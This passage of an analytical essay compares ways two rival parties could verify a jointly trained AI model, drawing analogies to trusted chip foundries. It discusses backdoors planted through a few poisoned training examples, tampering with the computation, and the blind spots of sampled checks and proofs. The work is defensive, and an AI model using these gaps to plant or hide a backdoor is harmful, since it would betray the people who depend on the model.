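
A and B could give their data and code to a third party, as the Pentagon gives its layouts to a trusted foundry. If the third party is honest, neither partner can tamper with the computation or see the other's data. But the third party would hold all the data and weights, so it could steal the model or plant a backdoor more easily than either partner could.

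The US government vets its trusted foundries, whereas A and B would both have to accept the people who run the neutral site, perhaps by letting each side reject any employee. They would also need to prevent the site's sale, because the vetting would achieve little if B could buy the site after A had handed over its data. IBM's plants passed to GlobalFoundries while the government depended on them, and IonQ bought a foundry that served its competitors.

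Scher and Thiergart call building computing infrastructure that two states both trust "a tall order", even if it is used only to rerun parts of each state's work. Training a whole model on such infrastructure would take far more machines. At $30,000 each, 100,000 AI chips cost $3 billion, excluding the building and the power.

Trusted foundries fell behind commercial ones largely because military orders could not pay for new plants. A neutral data center wouldn't have quite this problem, since it could buy the same chips as everyone else. It might still fall behind if both partners insisted on inspecting each new generation of chips before installing it and the inspection was slow.

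A much smaller neutral site might be an enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides its data even from the computer's owner. An enclave can also prove which program it is running, so A and B could let it run only code that both had approved. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's AI chips offer a version of this, but doubt that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced state. Enclaves in ordinary processors are too slow to do all the training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) estimates that training GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, entirely inside one would take 9.2 times as long as on a graphics chip. With either kind of chip, the company that makes the enclave becomes the neutral party, and the partners have to trust its chips.

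### Training twice and comparing

A and B could each run the entire training, with the same code, data and random numbers, and compare hashes of the resulting weights. A's own run shows what the weights should be, a reference that inspectors of a finished model lack. If the hashes match, A knows that B did not tamper with the computation, and A has to trust only its own computers. This requires a second training run, and both partners see all the data.

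Two ordinary runs of the same training program don't match exactly, even when nobody cheats. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum affects the answer. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the chip, the software and the number of machines. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. The same random seed produces different numbers on different chips, and using more machines can change the order of the training examples.

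Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, wrote software that fixes all of these choices, then used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They recorded a hash after each of the 80,957 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and should get the same numbers. The team had to restart the run several times from earlier checkpoints, and used the hashes to check that the repeated steps matched. But on the 48 chips used for the run, training was about five times slower than with standard optimized software.

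Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduced this overhead in *CertiSum* by avoiding the rounding. They train with 4-bit numbers, which can take only a few values. The chip adds up the products of these numbers with 24 bits of precision, which was enough to hold every intermediate result exactly in 99.2% of the sums they examined. Without rounding, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Their software runs a quick test to confirm that a sum was exact, and recomputes the sum more carefully if the test can't confirm it. In 200-step tests on a model with 8 billion weights, AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical results. On AMD chips, the method made training steps 11.8% to 60.5% slower for the larger inputs tested.

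If results matched across brands, A could train on AMD chips and B on Nvidia chips, and a trojan in one company's design would probably show up as a mismatch. This resembles ordering the same chip from two foundries and comparing the outputs. It has a similar weakness, because TSMC manufactures both chips in these tests.

Partners who agree to use the same hardware have an easier task. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one project lost about 20% of its speed by fixing the order of addition in matrix multiplication, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the entire training system for its V4 model deterministic. The method is therefore no longer confined to small models. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces the exact arithmetic of Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, with no change to the original run. It matched every large matrix multiplication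 in its tests. Ordinary processors are much slower, so A would probably use it to check samples of B's work rather than repeat all of it.

If the hashes differ, A and B can find where the runs diverged. They compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For 80,957 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons. *Verde* (2025) describes how a referee can settle such disputes by recomputing only the disputed part. Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the disputed step.

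Even if the two copies match, the agreed data could still be unsafe, because harmful examples in B's share would put the same backdoor in both. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not remove biases from a model, though it does establish which data could have caused them. The audit can expose a backdoor that came from undisclosed data, but they also note that a few examples are enough to plant one, and these could be in the disclosed data.

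Their training mix contained about 332 million documents. Suppose B had supplied half of them, including 100 harmful ones. A would need to examine about 5 million randomly chosen documents from B for a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful one. Software could read all of B's documents, but it would also have to recognize a harmful example that B had written to look ordinary. A chip buyer has the same difficulty detecting a trojan in a licensed block.

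### A small trusted checker

If a second full run is too expensive, or B does not want to show A its data, B could do the training and prove to A that it followed the agreement. The closest precedent is the verifiable ASIC, in which a slow trusted chip checks the computations of a fast untrusted one.

Cryptographic proofs can now cover some kinds of training, but generating them takes a lot of computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds on an AI chip for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Low-rank fine-tuning is a relatively easy case because it trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step, and a laptop could check each proof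 in about 8 milliseconds. With verifiable ASICs the verifier used most of the energy, but here the obstacle is the computation needed to generate the proofs.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026) consider that proving a language model's full training would take too much computation to be practical. A rough calculation supports them. With standard software, the 48 chips that trained OPEN-1B would process its 400 billion tokens in about four days. If a proof took 1,000 times as long, the same chips would need about 11 years. The real figure would probably be higher, because full training changes every weight.

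Liang and colleagues instead have the trainer prove how well the finished model performs. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove. This would stop B from exaggerating the model's abilities, but a model with a backdoor would still get a good score unless A's questions happened to include the trigger.

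Cheaper methods check the arithmetic without a full proof. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and a checker can test a product without repeating it. Suppose a chip multiplies these two matrices and makes one mistake:

- X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- Y has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The chip reports a product Z with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50.

The checker picks a random column of 0s and 1s, for example r = (1, 1). It multiplies Y by r to get (11, 15), then multiplies X by that result to get (41, 93). If Z were correct, multiplying Z by r would also give (41, 93), but it gives (41, 94). The checker would have missed the mistake with r = (1, 0). A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes all ten of ten independent tests at most once in 1,024.

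For matrices with n rows and n columns, each test takes about n² operations, while the multiplication takes about n³. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) found that ten tests added less than 1% to the work of multiplying the largest matrices on AI chips, though they added more with the 16-bit numbers common in training. A separate checker that A trusted would need to receive the matrices, which could be harder than doing the arithmetic. Unless both sides compute exactly, the checker would also have to tolerate small rounding differences, and a saboteur might hide small changes within them.

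A checker can also repeat a sample of the steps. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, a graphics chip does the training while an enclave recomputes some of the steps in the background. Checking at a 10% rate added 5.6% to GPT-2 Small's training time, and a 15% rate added 11.8%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar method to larger models, using an enclave to recompute sampled blocks of the work.

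As with sampled chips, small changes are the hardest to catch. If the enclave checks one step in ten at random, it has a 90% chance of missing a single step that B altered. If B has to alter 29 steps, the enclave has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9^29) of catching at least one.

### Watching the whole run

A and B could run the training in one building and monitor it together, as in Dai's proposal for secure joint construction. Their staff would jointly guard the doors, approve every change to the code and confirm that the machines load the agreed data. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access, including physical inspections, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet. They also expect employee interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective.

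Observers can see which machines are in the building and who touches them, but they can't tell whether the chips are running the agreed training program or another one. Foundry staff face a similar limit, but production records help them because the records show when a wafer has stopped for hours. Altered training could run on schedule, so its records would be useful only if someone recomputed part of the work. Observation is therefore most useful when combined with a rerun or a checker.

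The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed would make it harder for B to take a stolen copy of the model out of the building or send in instructions unnoticed. They also suggest tapping the cables between the machines, which could record the numbers in use to help reveal secret work inside.

Joint observation also requires A and B to give up the main advantage of training over the internet, which is that the machines can be in different places. They could staff one building around the clock, but they couldn't watch 330 scattered machines.

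The arrangements protect different things and rely on different people:

| Arrangement | Chip precedent | What it protects | Who must be honest | Where the precedent fails (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side holds a part | Split manufacturing | Some secrecy for weights or data | The coordinator, and most contributors if filters are to work | A saboteur doesn't need to find a target in the hidden part |
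| Neutral site | Trusted foundry | Each side's data, and the computation | The site's owner and staff, or the enclave's maker | Two rivals must agree on the vetting |
| Both train and compare | Comparing a chip with its layout | The computation | For each side, only its own computers | The agreed data may contain a backdoor |
| Small trusted checker | Verifiable ASICs | The computation, and secrecy if it uses proofs | The checker | Proving a full training run costs far too much |
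| Both watch | Inspectors and records at the foundry | Access to the machines, code and data | For each side, its own observers | Altered training need not leave a visible trace |

Training twice looks like the best starting point for A and B, because neither has to trust the other or a third party to know that the computation was done honestly. The extra time it takes has also fallen, with total training time dropping from about five times normal in OPEN-1B to less than twice normal in CertiSum, though CertiSum ran for only 200 steps. None of the five arrangements removes the need to examine the data.

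### Foundries and rivals have different reasons to behave

A foundry has a commercial reason not to sabotage the chips it makes. The Potomac Institute estimated that GlobalFoundries earned less than 2% of its revenue from the Trusted Foundry contract. If the company had been caught sabotaging a military chip, it would have risked much of its other revenue as well.

Open training runs also rely on money. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced a scoring system, later used by Covenant-72B, that pays participants in digital tokens according to how much their updates improve the model. This gives strangers a good reason to do useful work, but little reason for B to be honest if a backdoor is worth more to B than the fee. B might collect the fee too, since the backdoor leaves the model's ordinary performance intact.

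A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Let p be the chance that a cheater is caught in time, G the gain from cheating successfully, and L the loss if caught. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, as long as

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Suppose someone offers a foundry $10 million to plant a trojan, and the chance of being caught is 5%. The foundry should refuse if exposure would cost it more than $190 million, 19 times the bribe. A large foundry's future orders are worth far more than that, so even weak inspection may deter it.

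Suppose secret control of the joint model were worth $100 billion to B. At the same 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $1.9 trillion, which nobody could impose. At a 95% chance, about $5.3 billion would be enough. Rivals therefore need to detect cheating much more reliably than a chip buyer does, and before anyone uses the model, because B may have to succeed only once. Unlike a foundry, which still needs customers the year after it cheats successfully, B may no longer need its partner once it gains a decisive advantage.

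A and B could raise the penalty by each leaving a large deposit with a third party, to be forfeited if an audit finds tampering. The deposit would have to stay in place for as long as a backdoor might remain hidden, and both sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as proof.
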